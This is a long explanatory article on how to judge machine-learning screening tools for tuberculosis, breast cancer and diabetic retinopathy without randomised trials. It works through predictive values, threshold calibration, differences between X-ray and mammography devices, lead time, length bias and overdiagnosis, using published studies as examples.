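# Evidence standards for machine learning screening tools where randomised trials are absent

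## What screening software does, and what it means that trials are absent

Screening means testing people who have not sought care for a disease, to find those who need a further test. Health services screen for breast cancer with mammograms and for tuberculosis with chest X-rays. They photograph the back of the eye in people with diabetes to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can lead to blindness and often causes no symptoms until late. For most of the history of these programmes, a trained person read every image. Companies now sell software that reads them. Developers train a machine learning model on thousands of images labelled with a diagnosis or an expert's opinion, and the model then scores each new image for signs of the disease. In tuberculosis screening, this software is usually called computer-aided detection, or CAD.

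The software appeals most to health ministries with few people to read images. The International Centre for Eye Health (ICEH) in London notes in *Could AI widen global health inequalities?* (2026) that the UK has about 33 doctors for every 10,000 people, while Tanzania has 1.3.

### One person's path through a programme

Suppose a 45-year-old woman lives in a rural district with no radiologist, where the government is screening for tuberculosis. Programme staff decide who is eligible, perhaps every adult in the district, and invite her. A team with a van takes a digital X-ray of her chest, and software on a laptop scores the image in under a minute. Her score is above the threshold that programme managers have already set for further testing, so a nurse asks her for sputum and sends it for a more accurate second test, called the confirmatory test. Here it is a rapid molecular test that detects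 the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium. If it is positive, a clinician starts her on several months of antibiotics, and somebody should record whether she finished them and recovered.

In *Screening programmes* (2020), a guide for governments, the World Health Organization (WHO) sets out much the same steps and warns that a programme works only if all of them are in place. The software does one of them. The woman can drop out at any of the others because the invitation never reaches her, she cannot cough up sputum, the laboratory has run out of supplies, or the clinic is a day's travel away. WHO describes health ministries that pay for the screening test and leave the further investigations to services that have no spare capacity. The later steps differ by disease (an ophthalmologist's laser for the retina, a biopsy and surgery for the breast), but even a perfect reading does not help a person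 who is not then treated.

If the same woman had come to a clinic with a three-week cough, using the same X-ray and score would have been triage, which means sorting people who come with symptoms into those who do and do not need a further test. Diagnosis is the job of the confirmatory test and the clinician. WHO defines screening, triage and diagnosis separately for tuberculosis, and notes that programmes can use CAD for screening or triage. Its guidelines let programmes replace human readers with software for both purposes in people aged 15 and over, but the recommendation is conditional and WHO rates the evidence for it as low in certainty.

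The two uses need different evidence. The coughing patient has asked for help and the clinic has to do something, whereas the woman in the district felt well when the van arrived. Most of the people who queue with her have no tuberculosis to treat, but the test can still worry them or send them for needless investigation. For these reasons, the UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC, 2026), which advises on screening in Britain, sets a higher standard of proof for screening than for most other care. It does not accept that a promising test or technology is enough on its own.

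### Accuracy, in words

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. To measure either, researchers compare the test's results with a reference standard, which is the test or judgement they treat as the truth about who has the disease.

A study of tuberculosis software in Chinese township health centres illustrates these terms. Its results appear in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a systematic review by Peter Wadie and colleagues in JMIR AI. Of the 3,705 people studied, 76 had tuberculosis by the reference standard. The software flagged 70 of them, a sensitivity of 92.1%, while the local radiologists flagged 25. Of the 3,629 people without the disease, the software cleared 3,431, a specificity of 94.5%, while the radiologists cleared 3,604. The software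 therefore found 45 more cases than the radiologists but raised 173 more false alarms. Wadie and colleagues judged the study to be at very high risk of bias, partly because of its reference standard, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

Moving the threshold to raise sensitivity lowers specificity. Wilson and Jungner's *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968) gives the example of 100 people, 20 of whom are anaemic. A cut-off of 12 grams of haemoglobin per 100 ml of blood catches 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags 10 of the 80 healthy people. A cut-off of 10 grams catches only 15 but wrongly flags only 2. The same applies to software scores. In a Philippine study in the JMIR AI review, tuberculosis software had a sensitivity of 95.6% and a specificity of 28.1%. The reviewers attributed this to a deliberate choice to miss as few cases as possible. The chance that a flagged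 person is ill depends on both numbers and on how common the disease is.

### What a trial of screening compares

A sensitive screening test may not make a population healthier. Cancer Research UK's *How are cancer screening programmes decided in the UK* (2025) describes how Canada began screening one-year-olds for neuroblastoma, a rare childhood cancer, in the 1990s. The test worked as intended. The programme found more cases, and the tumours were real, but deaths did not fall and many children had treatment they did not need. Canada, Japan, the USA and Germany withdrew their programmes.

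In a randomised trial of screening, investigators divide a population by chance, invite one group for screening and leave the other to usual care. Some years later they count the deaths, or the cases of blindness or advanced disease, in both groups, including people who ignored the invitation and people whom the test wrongly cleared. Because only chance decided who was invited, a difference in deaths larger than chance would produce is the effect of offering screening. Comparing people who attended with people who did not would make the programme look more effective than it is because, as WHO points out, better-off people at lower risk are the most likely to attend. A trial also measures the effect of the whole screening pathway, including lost samples and missed appointments, whereas an accuracy study measures a single step.

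Screening committees consider more than trial evidence. They still usually start from the ten principles that Wilson and Jungner wrote for WHO. The disease should be an important problem, with an early stage that doctors can recognise and a course they understand. There should be an accepted treatment, an agreed policy on whom to treat, and facilities for diagnosis and treatment. The test should be suitable, and acceptable to the people who take it. The cost should be in proportion to other medical spending, and case-finding should continue over time. Wilson and Jungner thought the ability to treat was perhaps the most important of the ten. Image-reading software bears mainly on the suitability of the test, and perhaps on cost.

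None of Wilson and Jungner's ten criteria mentions a randomised trial, although their report argues for testing early treatment by experiment. In *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age*, Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues gathered more than 50 sets of screening criteria from the following 40 years. They found that most overlapped with the original ten and that the additions included a focus on evidence-based care. The UK NSC's current *Criteria for a population screening programme* include evidence from high-quality randomised trials that the programme reduces deaths or illness.

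### Four meanings of "no trial"

When someone objects that a screening tool has no trial behind it, the objection can describe four quite different states of knowledge.

For a given disease, nobody may ever have compared screening with no screening, whether people or software read the images. This is nearly true of diabetic retinopathy. In *Thirty-Two Years Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Single Centre*, Codicè, Sanavia and colleagues (2026) trace the evidence that screening prevents sight loss to one national programme, in England, where legal blindness became less common, and to a few older reports from elsewhere. They add the records of 18,161 patients at their own clinic in Turin. Among 823 who had laser treatment for disease at the centre of the retina, median sharpness of vision was the same about five and a half years later. That is encouraging, but the clinic had screened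 all of these patients, so its records cannot show how many would have lost their sight without screening. A randomised trial in this field may well answer a different question. In *Individualised screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Broadbent, Sampson and colleagues (2019) designed a trial that compares yearly screening with intervals fitted to each person's risk, so both groups are screened.

The evidence for breast cancer screening is stronger, because investigators tested it in randomised trials, though with human readers. Patient.info's *Screening programmes in the UK* cites a 2021 review of ten randomised trials with 616,641 women, in which mammography reduced deaths from breast cancer at ages 50 to 69. A health service that gives some of the reading to software assumes that this benefit will remain. That assumption is reasonable if the software finds the same cancers at the same stage,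 but weaker if it finds a different mix.

Investigators may have tested the software itself in a trial, but only in a rich health system. The main example is MASAI, a randomised trial of software-supported mammogram reading in Sweden's breast screening programme. WHO cautions that a trial's balance of benefit and harm may not hold in another country, because it depends on how common the disease is, how healthy the invited people are and how well the service runs. Local conditions also affected human readers in Belarus, which piloted breast screening from 2016. Radiologists used to patients with symptoms sent about 20% of women for further assessment, far more than the country could handle. Research on eye software is also concentrated in a few countries. A study described by ICEH mapped 6,362 papers on AI in ophthalmology and found that China and the United States produced almost half of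 them, but paper counts do not measure whether the software helps anyone.

A trial in a poor country may also measure something other than health. In Malawi, investigators randomised adults who came to a clinic with a cough, and their main outcome was how soon patients started tuberculosis treatment. This was also triage, not screening. Quicker treatment should reduce illness and the spread of infection, but the size of the benefit depends on what would have happened otherwise. It may save the life of a patient whom the clinic would have sent home untreated, but it does little for one who would have started the same drugs a week later.

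### Why the trials are missing

Trials are absent in large part because they need so many participants. Suppose five in every 1,000 people would die of a disease during a trial, and screening prevents one of those five deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the conventional 5% significance level, investigators need about 70,000 people in each group, and they have to follow them until the deaths occur. An accuracy study needs about 140 people with the disease to estimate a sensitivity of around 90% to within five percentage points, and it can stop when the reference standard results come back. A company or ministry with a limited budget will usually pay for the accuracy study. The UK NSC reviews evidence but does not fund or commission primary research.

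The software is also updated faster than disease develops. The products in the JMIR AI review have version numbers, such as EyeArt 2.1.0 for retinal photographs and qXR 3 for chest X-rays. A trial with ten years of follow-up would probably report on a version that its maker had long since replaced, and readers would have to decide whether the result still applied.

The shortage of specialists that creates demand for the software also makes it harder to test. A trial needs clinicians to confirm and treat the disease. It also needs a comparison group, and where no one is available to read the images, that group's images would go unread, which local doctors may be unwilling to defend. Wilson and Jungner described a similar problem in 1968, arguing that once doctors generally believe early treatment works, it becomes unethical to assign anyone to go without it, and the belief is accepted untested.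 The UK NSC's *Evidence review criteria* acknowledge that trials may be neither feasible nor ethical in some high-risk groups, but still call for them wherever they can be done.

### How large the gap is

Wadie and colleagues give the best recent measure. They searched four databases for studies published from 2018 to November 2025 on AI that reads images at the point of care, in clinics, homes, villages and mobile vans rather than radiology departments. They kept 20 studies out of 2,113 records, with about 78,000 patients in 15 countries. Five studies were on tuberculosis, three on breast cancer, and two on diabetic retinopathy or other sight-threatening eye disease.

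They then sorted the studies by the outcome closest to patient health that each had measured. Three reported accuracy alone, thirteen reported process measures such as time to diagnosis, and four documented what clinicians did in response to the software. None measured whether patients ended up healthier.

Reported accuracy is high, with a median sensitivity of 93.6% and a median specificity of 90.6%, but the reviewers rated the certainty of these figures as very low, the lowest level on GRADE, the standard scale for confidence in medical evidence. They put 14 of the 20 studies at high or very high risk of bias. The most common fault, also in 14 studies, was verification bias, which arises when only people with suspicious results receive the reference standard. Cases the software missed then go undetected, so its sensitivity looks higher than it is. In the six sounder studies, median sensitivity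 was 90% and median specificity was 85%. The "very low" rating applies only to the accuracy estimates, because the reviewers had no evidence on patient benefit to rate.

The reviewers left out fixed X-ray machines and conventional mammography, did not search trial registers, and read only reports in English. The Malawi trial is not among their 20 studies, and the large mammography trials were never eligible. Their finding of no patient outcomes therefore applies to portable tools, which are also the ones that ministries with few specialists are most likely to buy. A lack of patients does not explain the missing outcomes, since one study included 30,405 people in the UK's diabetic eye screening programme and another included 25,598 people at mobile units in India. The reviewers thought that tracking outcomes would have been feasible in both.

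## Prevalence, thresholds and the meaning of a positive result

A woman whose X-ray scores above the threshold will want to know how likely she is to have tuberculosis. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are ill. Calculating it requires the tool's sensitivity and specificity as well as the prevalence, the share of the tested population that has the disease.

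The proportion of flagged people who are ill depends on how common the disease is. If software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% screens 100,000 people, of whom 500 (0.5%) have tuberculosis, it will flag 450 of the 500 and 29,850 of the 99,500 people without the disease. A nurse will then ask 30,300 people for sputum, of whom 1.5% have tuberculosis. If 15% of the 100,000 had the disease, the same software would flag 13,500 people with it and 25,500 without it, so 35% of those flagged would be ill.

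| Per 100,000 people | Prevalence 0.5% | Prevalence 15% |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 500 | 15,000 |
| Ill and flagged | 450 | 13,500 |
| Ill and missed | 50 | 1,500 |
| Not ill but flagged | 29,850 | 25,500 |
| Positive predictive value | 1.5% | 35% |

Both prevalences are realistic. WHO expects tuberculosis in fewer than 5% of people in screening programmes and in 10% to 20% of patients in triage. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) cite a national estimate of 0.3% for Uganda in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*. The software in this example would meet WHO's minimum targets for a sensitive screening test, which they quote as 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity.

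The general formula is the same count written as proportions:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of the population that is ill and flagged, and the denominator adds the share that is well and flagged. At 0.5% prevalence this gives 0.0045 ÷ (0.0045 + 0.2985), or 1.5%.

The software flags 90% of people with the disease and 30% of people without it, so a flag triples a person's odds of having the disease, whatever the prevalence. In the low-prevalence district, the odds rise from 1:199 to 3:199. In the clinic, they rise from 15:85 to 45:85. A flagged patient at the clinic is more likely to be ill because she was far more likely to be ill before the X-ray.

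At low prevalence, better specificity raises the positive predictive value much more than better sensitivity does. If the software caught all 500 cases, it would still be under 2%. If the software kept its 90% sensitivity and reached 95% specificity, false alarms would fall to 4,975 and the positive predictive value would rise to 8%. A negative result is more reliable where the disease is rare. Among people the software clears, about 1 in 1,400 in the district has tuberculosis, compared with 1 in 41 at the clinic.

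The formula also overstates the performance of software that moves from clinics to villages, because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. WHO points out that screening finds earlier disease than triage does, so the software may need a different threshold to reach the same accuracy, or may not reach it. This change in accuracy with the mix of mild and severe disease is called the spectrum effect.

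### What the confirmatory test leaves behind

Few clinicians would start months of antibiotics on a 1.5% chance of disease, so the flagged people take a confirmatory test. Suppose this test has a specificity of 98% and misses nobody. In the low-prevalence district, 2% of the 29,850 healthy people would test positive, giving about 600 false positives and 450 true ones. More than half of the people with two positive tests would not have tuberculosis. At 15% prevalence, the same test would give 510 false positives and 13,500 true ones.

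Real tests are less accurate. Many programmes use Xpert Ultra, a molecular test run on the GeneXpert machine. In pooled studies that used sputum culture as the reference standard, its sensitivity was about 91% and its specificity about 96%. At those rates, the district would have about 410 true positives and 1,200 false positives, so only about a quarter of the people with a confirmed result would be ill, compared with 92% at the clinic.

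The figure for the district is probably too pessimistic. The pooled studies mainly enrolled patients whom doctors already suspected of having tuberculosis, and some of those patients had had it before. Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2021) note in *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* that Xpert can stay falsely positive for many months after successful treatment. In the Ugandan screening data, only 17 of the 2,166 people with the lowest qualifying scores tested positive. Even if all 17 results were wrong, the false-positive rate in that group would be 0.8%, not 4%. At 0.8%, the district would have about 240 false positives and 410 true ones, so more than a third of the people starting treatment would still not need it.

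The same counts give the laboratory's workload. In the district it runs 30,300 tests for 450 ill people, or 67 tests for each. Because Xpert Ultra misses some of those people, the figure rises to 74 tests for each confirmed case. At the clinic the laboratory runs about three tests for each ill person. Without the software it would have to test everyone, which would take 200 tests per ill person in the district and about seven at the clinic. The software therefore removes 60% to 70% of the tests in both places, but misses a tenth of the cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) identifies the volume of confirmatory tests as a key driver of a programme's costs.

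### How a score becomes a decision

The software's scores usually run from 0 to 100 or 0 to 1, but a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of tuberculosis. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a South African comparison of 12 products in which a threshold of 0.5 gave sensitivities from below 50% to 89.1%.

A software update can also change the scores a product gives. In another comparison that Chen and colleagues review, the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61 when the company Lunit updated its software. If a programme had kept its old threshold, specificity would have fallen from 45.8% to 23.1%, and its laboratory would have had to handle the extra false positives.

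A Philippine project in the same review estimated that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 would increase the share of tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9% and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. The Nigerian study *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening* cites earlier work in the country's rural north-east, where a threshold of 0.5 required 435 tests, compared with 738 at 0.3, and still found 89.4% of confirmed cases.

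### Calibrating a threshold in Manila

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest published account of a programme choosing its threshold. In Tondo, a very crowded and poor district of Manila, Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) X-rayed people aged 15 and over from a truck. Version 7 of CAD4TB scored each image from 0 to 100. Anyone who scored above the threshold or had symptoms gave sputum for Xpert Ultra.

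The team based its threshold on the share of people its radiologists had referred before the software arrived, which was 224 of 641, or 35%. It ran the same 641 X-rays through CAD4TB and found that the 224th highest score was 27. It set the threshold slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases at the start.

The project then calculated that it could refer at most 35% of the people it screened, because the laboratory could accept 30 software referrals a day and the truck could screen up to 87 people. In the first two weeks it referred 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28. This was weak evidence for a change, since 35% of 88 is 31 people, only two fewer than it referred. But many residents of Tondo move often for work, and staff feared that people would be gone before a slow result came back. The project also bought two more GeneXpert machines and hired technicians.

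After nearly eight months with a threshold of 28, the team found that 7 of 473 people scoring 28 to 31 had a positive test (1.5%), compared with 12 of 347 people scoring 32 to 35 (3.5%). It then raised the threshold to 32. Over the whole period, the project screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases with 3,994 tests, about six tests per case.

The table below uses the samples collected from people who scored 28 or more. For each threshold, the last column gives the number of extra tests per extra case found, compared with the next higher threshold.

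| Threshold | Tests | Cases found | Extra tests per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 639 | 252 | (2.5 tests per case overall) |
| 50 | 854 | 291 | 5.5 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 17 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 30 |
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | 57 |

Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 saved 402 tests and missed seven cases. Raising it to 60, as the manufacturer recommends, would have saved 1,579 tests and missed 88 of the 340 cases, or 25.9%. Carnimeo and colleagues also give the loss at 60 as 15.5%, but that figure counts only the 39 cases lost between 50 and 60, divided by the 252 remaining at 60.

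The larger uncertainty is about people who scored below the threshold. Most of those who scored under 28 and had no symptoms never gave sputum, so nobody knows how many had tuberculosis. The 340 cases are the ones the project found, and the study's reported sensitivities of 96% and 97% for its thresholds apply only to people who scored high enough to be tested. The share of screened people with a positive test also fell from 4.9% to 4.2% after the threshold changed to 32. Seven missed cases in 340 would explain only about a seventh of that drop. The rest may be chance, or the truck may have visited neighbourhoods with less disease.

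In interviews with 15 staff and officials, some distrusted the software when it cleared an X-ray on which they could see something wrong. They accepted that any screening method misses people, partly because someone whose disease progressed would probably come back with symptoms. That is reasonable as far as the patient's own health goes, but she may infect others before she returns.

### The same threshold on another machine

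The Manila threshold applies to one version of one product and to the equipment in one project. WHO found that accuracy varied substantially between settings even with the same software and threshold, and it tells programmes to calibrate for each setting. Some of this variation comes from the people screened, and some can come from the X-ray machine.

The clearest measurements of how the imaging machine affects results come from mammography. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial product on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used machines from three makers. With the same threshold score of 23 out of 100 for every machine, the software flagged 23.5% of the images from Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from Philips machines. It caught 67 of 74 cancers on Siemens and 23 of 35 on Philips,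 where radiologists had found 33 of the 35. The women screened on the different machines were similar, and after adjustment for age, breast density and other factors, the Philips images still scored about ten points lower than the rest.

Separate thresholds for each machine (37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips) cut the share of images flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% overall. Sensitivity on Philips rose only to 77%. That figure is probably too high, because Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same images they used to test them. An executive at the software's maker told them that its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

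A fixed adjustment for Philips machines would not correct this, because the error can run in either direction. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025) tested three products on GE and Philips images and found the opposite error. A threshold set on GE images and applied to Philips images raised false positives by 442% for one product and 63% for another. A likely cause, according to *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026), is that mammography software learns from processed images, so it may do worse on images from machines with different processing or acquisition settings. Such shifts can also appear only once a programme is running, as when NHS sites tried Google's mammography software on live cases and found that they had to reset the threshold (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical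 implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026).

The evidence for chest X-rays is weaker. Codlin and colleagues tested 12 tuberculosis products on images from two X-ray systems in Vietnam. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than one without it. Two of the seven best products had significantly different results on the two systems, at 0.81 against 0.72 and 0.77 against 0.65. But the systems had also X-rayed different people. On one, 29 of 493 had tuberculosis, and on the other, 104 of 539 did. *Early Evaluation of an Ultra-Portable X-ray System for Tuberculosis Active Case Finding* reports no significant difference in software scores between a portable system and a standard one. A programme that changes its X-ray machines should check whether the software's scores have changed, but it need not assume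 that they have.

### Testing everyone above the same estimated risk

A programme can choose a threshold by deciding the most tests it will do to find one more case, then finding the score that matches. If the limit is 50 tests, it should test everyone whose chance of a positive result is at least 2%. Manila's change fits this rule, although the team did not use it. The chance was below 2% for scores from 28 to 31 and above 2% in the next band up.

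The same rule can give different groups different thresholds. Sung and colleagues used the Ugandan data to estimate the score at which 2% of people in each group would test positive. On a scale of 0 to 1, it was 0.47 for men under 40, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for women under 40 and 0.89 for older women. Women in the study had less tuberculosis than men, and older people had more lung abnormalities from other causes, so the same shadow on an X-ray was less likely to be tuberculosis in an older woman. Thresholds are set this way because, if one group yields a case for every 20 extra tests and another for every 100, moving tests to the first group finds more cases with the same supplies.

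At the same specificity, setting thresholds by age and sex raised estimated sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9%. A nurse would also have to explain why a woman of 60 who scores 0.8 goes home while a man of 25 who scores 0.5 gives sputum. The man's risk is higher despite his lower score, so the rule treats equal risks equally, but an older woman who has tuberculosis is more likely to be missed than she would be under a single threshold set for the same workload. For most programmes, finding two more cases in a hundred probably does not justify using four thresholds.

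### Who should set it

The manufacturer often sets the threshold by default. Gelaw, Kik and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis*, list three recommended thresholds for Lunit's product and two for qXR, while users of CAD4TB version 6 had to choose their own. According to *Scanned* (2025), a study of global investment in this software, many users do not know that they can change the threshold. A manufacturer can report how its product performs at each score, but it does not know how many tests a district can run or how the district weighs a missed case against an unnecessary test. Choosing the threshold is therefore a public health decision that the programme should make. Chen and colleagues would also involve the affected communities.

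Programmes then need evidence to choose a threshold. WHO's 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, provides a research protocol for collecting it, but Carnimeo and colleagues judge the study too demanding for some programmes. Their own method is cheaper but cannot measure how many cases the threshold misses. Chen and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of the people the software clears. This is the right check, but it is expensive. If one cleared person in 1,000 has tuberculosis, a programme has to test several thousand to find a handful of cases.

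When no one chooses a threshold deliberately, the supply of tests determines it. *Diagnostic accuracy of computer aided reading of chest x-ray*, a study from Pakistan, used a threshold of 70 to make rational use of GeneXpert cartridges, and clinicians reviewed the people who scored below it. Working within a real limit is reasonable, since samples waiting in a queue help nobody, but the limit can change without anyone asking how many more cases will be missed.

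If the Manila laboratory had lost half of its 2,218 tests, a threshold between 40 and 50 would have kept referrals within its capacity and missed about a tenth of the cases. If it had then lost half of the remaining tests, the threshold would have had to rise above 60, missing more than a quarter of the cases. Only the first of these losses is tolerable, so a ministry should know how many cases would be missed before it cuts the budget for cartridges.

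Another option for a programme short of tests but not of X-rays is to keep the high threshold and screen more people. If the extra people had resembled the first, Manila's 2,218 tests would have been enough to screen about three and a half times as many people at a threshold of 60, and would have found some 870 cases instead of 340. But each ill person screened would have been less likely to be diagnosed, and staff would have had to be careful not to tell people who scored below 60 that they were free of tuberculosis.

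## Lead time, length bias and overdiagnosis

The threshold calculations counted every extra case found as a gain. Finding a case is a gain only if early treatment changes the person's outcome, which a count of cases cannot show. Programmes therefore often cite survival time after diagnosis, but this can increase even if nobody lives longer.

### Lead time

Suppose a group of people have a cancer that no treatment can slow, and all of them will die of it at 70. Without screening, they notice symptoms, a doctor diagnoses them at 67, and they live three more years, so five-year survival is 0%. With screening, software flags their images at 62 and a biopsy confirms the cancer. They still die at 70, but that is now eight years after diagnosis, so five-year survival is 100%.

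The five years from 62 to 67 are the lead time, the time by which screening brings a diagnosis forward. Lead time lengthens survival after diagnosis whether or not treatment works. If early treatment helped a little and these people lived to 71 instead of 70, survival after diagnosis would rise from three years to nine, but only one of the six extra years would be a real gain. Lead time has the same effect on years of sight after diagnosis. If a man with diabetes will go blind at 60 whenever his retinopathy is found, he has two years of sight after diagnosis if an optician finds it at 58, and ten if a camera finds it at 50.

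To subtract the lead time, researchers must estimate it with models, because nobody can observe when symptoms would have appeared in a person who has already been treated. Voss, Krag and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of overdiagnosis in randomised trials of cancer screening*, note that these models tend to include cancers that would never have caused symptoms, and that some individual cancers have a much longer lead time than the average. A randomised trial avoids the problem by counting deaths per person invited, which does not depend on the date of diagnosis.

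### Length bias

Screening also finds a different mix of disease than diagnosis from symptoms does. Suppose a disease has a fast form, which an X-ray can detect for one year before symptoms start, and a slow form, which an X-ray can detect for four years. If 100 people develop each form every year, then on any given day 100 people have detectable fast disease and 400 have detectable slow disease. A single screen would therefore find four slow cases for every fast one, whereas equal numbers of each would come to the clinic with symptoms.

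Suppose that 20% of people with the fast form and 80% of people with the slow form live for five years, however doctors find the disease. Five-year survival among people diagnosed from symptoms is 50%. Among people the van finds, it is 68%, because 20 of the 100 fast cases and 320 of the 400 slow ones survive. The difference comes from length bias, the tendency of screening to find slow-growing disease more often than fast-growing disease.

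Repeated screening reduces length bias but does not remove it. Suppose the van returns every two years, and between visits 200 people develop the slow form and 200 the fast form. The van finds all 200 slow cases but only 100 of the fast ones, because the other 100 people fall ill before it returns. The cases that surface between visits are therefore all fast, which is why investigators count interval cancers, those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next is due, as they did in the MASAI trial.

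A more sensitive tool can find more cases without changing the mix of fast and slow ones. If it doubled both detectable periods, the van's first visit would find 200 fast cases and 800 slow ones, and 400 of the 500 extra cases would be slow. The same problem arises when a tuberculosis programme reports that people found by its van recover more often than clinic patients, because some of those found by the van would have done better anyway.

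### Overdiagnosis

Some disease progresses so slowly that it never causes symptoms. Overdiagnosis is the detection of real disease that would never have harmed the person, either because the disease stops progressing or shrinks by itself or because the person dies of something else first. For example, the Canadian neuroblastoma screening programme found more tumours without reducing deaths.

Overdiagnosis is different from a false positive. A woman with a false positive on a mammogram has no cancer, and a biopsy will usually show this within weeks. An overdiagnosed woman does have cancer by the pathologist's definition. Her test results were all correct, and she may have surgery and radiotherapy and believe that screening saved her life. Better specificity or a better confirmatory test reduces false positives but does not prevent overdiagnosis. Voss and colleagues stress that clinicians cannot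 tell which patients are overdiagnosed, so they offer treatment or monitoring to everyone diagnosed.

Overdiagnosis also raises survival. If 400 of 1,000 patients are alive five years after diagnosis, survival is 40%. If screening adds 1,000 people with harmless tumours, all of whom live, then 1,400 of 2,000 are alive and survival is 70%, although 600 people have died in both cases.

### How trials measure it

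Since nobody can identify an overdiagnosed person, researchers look for extra diagnoses in the screened group of a randomised trial. Suppose 100 people in each group would develop symptoms of cancer each year, and screening brings diagnosis forward by three years. After five years, the comparison group has 500 diagnoses. The screened group has 800, because screening has also found cancers that would have caused symptoms in years six to eight.

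Suppose screening finds every cancer three years early, so that after five years the screened group has 800 diagnosed cancers and an equal-sized comparison group has 500. None of the 300 extra cancers is overdiagnosed. If screening then stops and counting continues, the comparison group adds 100 cases a year while the screened group adds none, and by year eight both have 800. If screening had also found 80 harmless tumours, the screened group would have 880 at year eight, and the excess of 80 would be permanent. Stopping the count at year five would give an excess of 380 and overstate overdiagnosis almost fivefold. Follow-up after screening stops must therefore last longer than the lead time.

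The opposite error, underestimating overdiagnosis, occurs when people in the comparison group are screened too. They may pay for screening themselves, or the investigators may offer it at the end of the trial. Screening then finds harmless tumours in both groups, which narrows the difference in diagnoses between them.

Voss and colleagues reviewed 19 trials of screening for breast, lung, liver, prostate and ovarian cancer. Most were designed to measure deaths, and only one, a mammography trial that began in Malmö, Sweden, in 1976, had a low risk of bias on every criterion. It recorded 780 breast cancers among 13,107 women invited for screening and 698 among 13,133 who were not. After adjustment for the slightly different group sizes, the invited group had about 83 extra cancers, and the percentage this represents depends on the denominator used.

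| Extra cancers as a share of | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening found | 298 | 28% |
| All cancers in the invited group | 780 | 11% |
| Cancers expected without screening | 697 | 12% |
| Women invited | 13,107 | 0.6% |

All four percentages describe the same 83 women. The right figure is 28% for a woman who has just learned that screening found her cancer, 0.6% for a woman deciding whether to accept an invitation, and 12% for a ministry planning surgical capacity. Much of the public disagreement about the frequency of overdiagnosis comes from comparing figures with different denominators.

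The 28% figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 52%, or about 12 to 155 of the 298 screen-detected cancers. Voss and colleagues pooled the 12 trials without a high risk of bias on the most important points and estimated that 27% of breast cancers found by mammography were overdiagnosed. They give an overall range of 17% to 38% across types of screening, but the 38%, for prostate cancer, comes from pooling trials that they had excluded from the more reliable analysis. For lung cancer found on chest X-rays, a single trial gave an estimate of 27%, with an interval from below zero to 64%, which is compatible with no overdiagnosis.

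Estimates of overdiagnosis for the same test can differ widely. Voss and colleagues estimated that 31% of the lung cancers found by low-dose CT scans were overdiagnosed. *Screening for lung cancer* (Fernández-Sáenz, de la Torre-Perez and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at 7%, or 222 extra cancers per 100,000 people screened. One reason for the difference is that Fernández-Sáenz and colleagues accepted only trials with at least six years of follow-up after screening ended, which excluded a Danish trial for which Voss and colleagues had calculated 67%. The lower figure is probably less inflated by lead time, but it rests on three trials, and Fernández-Sáenz and colleagues rate its certainty as low.

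None of these trials tested modern software. The Malmö women had film mammograms read by humans, so the 28% may not apply to a programme in which software marks smaller lesions on digital images.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea shows what overdiagnosis can look like in a whole country. Its government began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. The programme did not cover thyroid cancer, but many clinics already had ultrasound machines and sold a thyroid scan as an extra for $30 to $50. The physician H. Gilbert Welch, interviewed in The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, had reported with two colleagues that thyroid cancer diagnoses rose 15-fold over two decades while the death rate stayed flat.

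In *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2016) examined the medical records of 5,796 thyroid cancer patients from 1999, 2005 and 2008. Thyroid cancer incidence rose from 6.4 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 40.7 in 2008, and tumours smaller than 20 mm made up 94.4% of the increase. Over the same period, the share of cases diagnosed through screening rose from 15% to 56%, and median tumour size fell from 18 mm to 8 mm.

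If surgeons had been removing small tumours that would otherwise have grown, large tumours should have become rarer. Among patients who came with symptoms, the incidence of tumours of 30 mm or more did not change. Nine years may be too short for such an effect to appear in a slow-growing cancer, but the stable death rate also suggests overdiagnosis.

Tumours that had already reached nearby tissue or lymph nodes, which doctors would normally take as a sign of danger, made up 62% of the increase. Some researchers therefore think that part of the rise in thyroid cancer is real, and point to the United States, where large tumours also became more common. A real rise could explain the Korean figures only if treatment had improved just fast enough to keep deaths level, and Park and colleagues found no major improvement.

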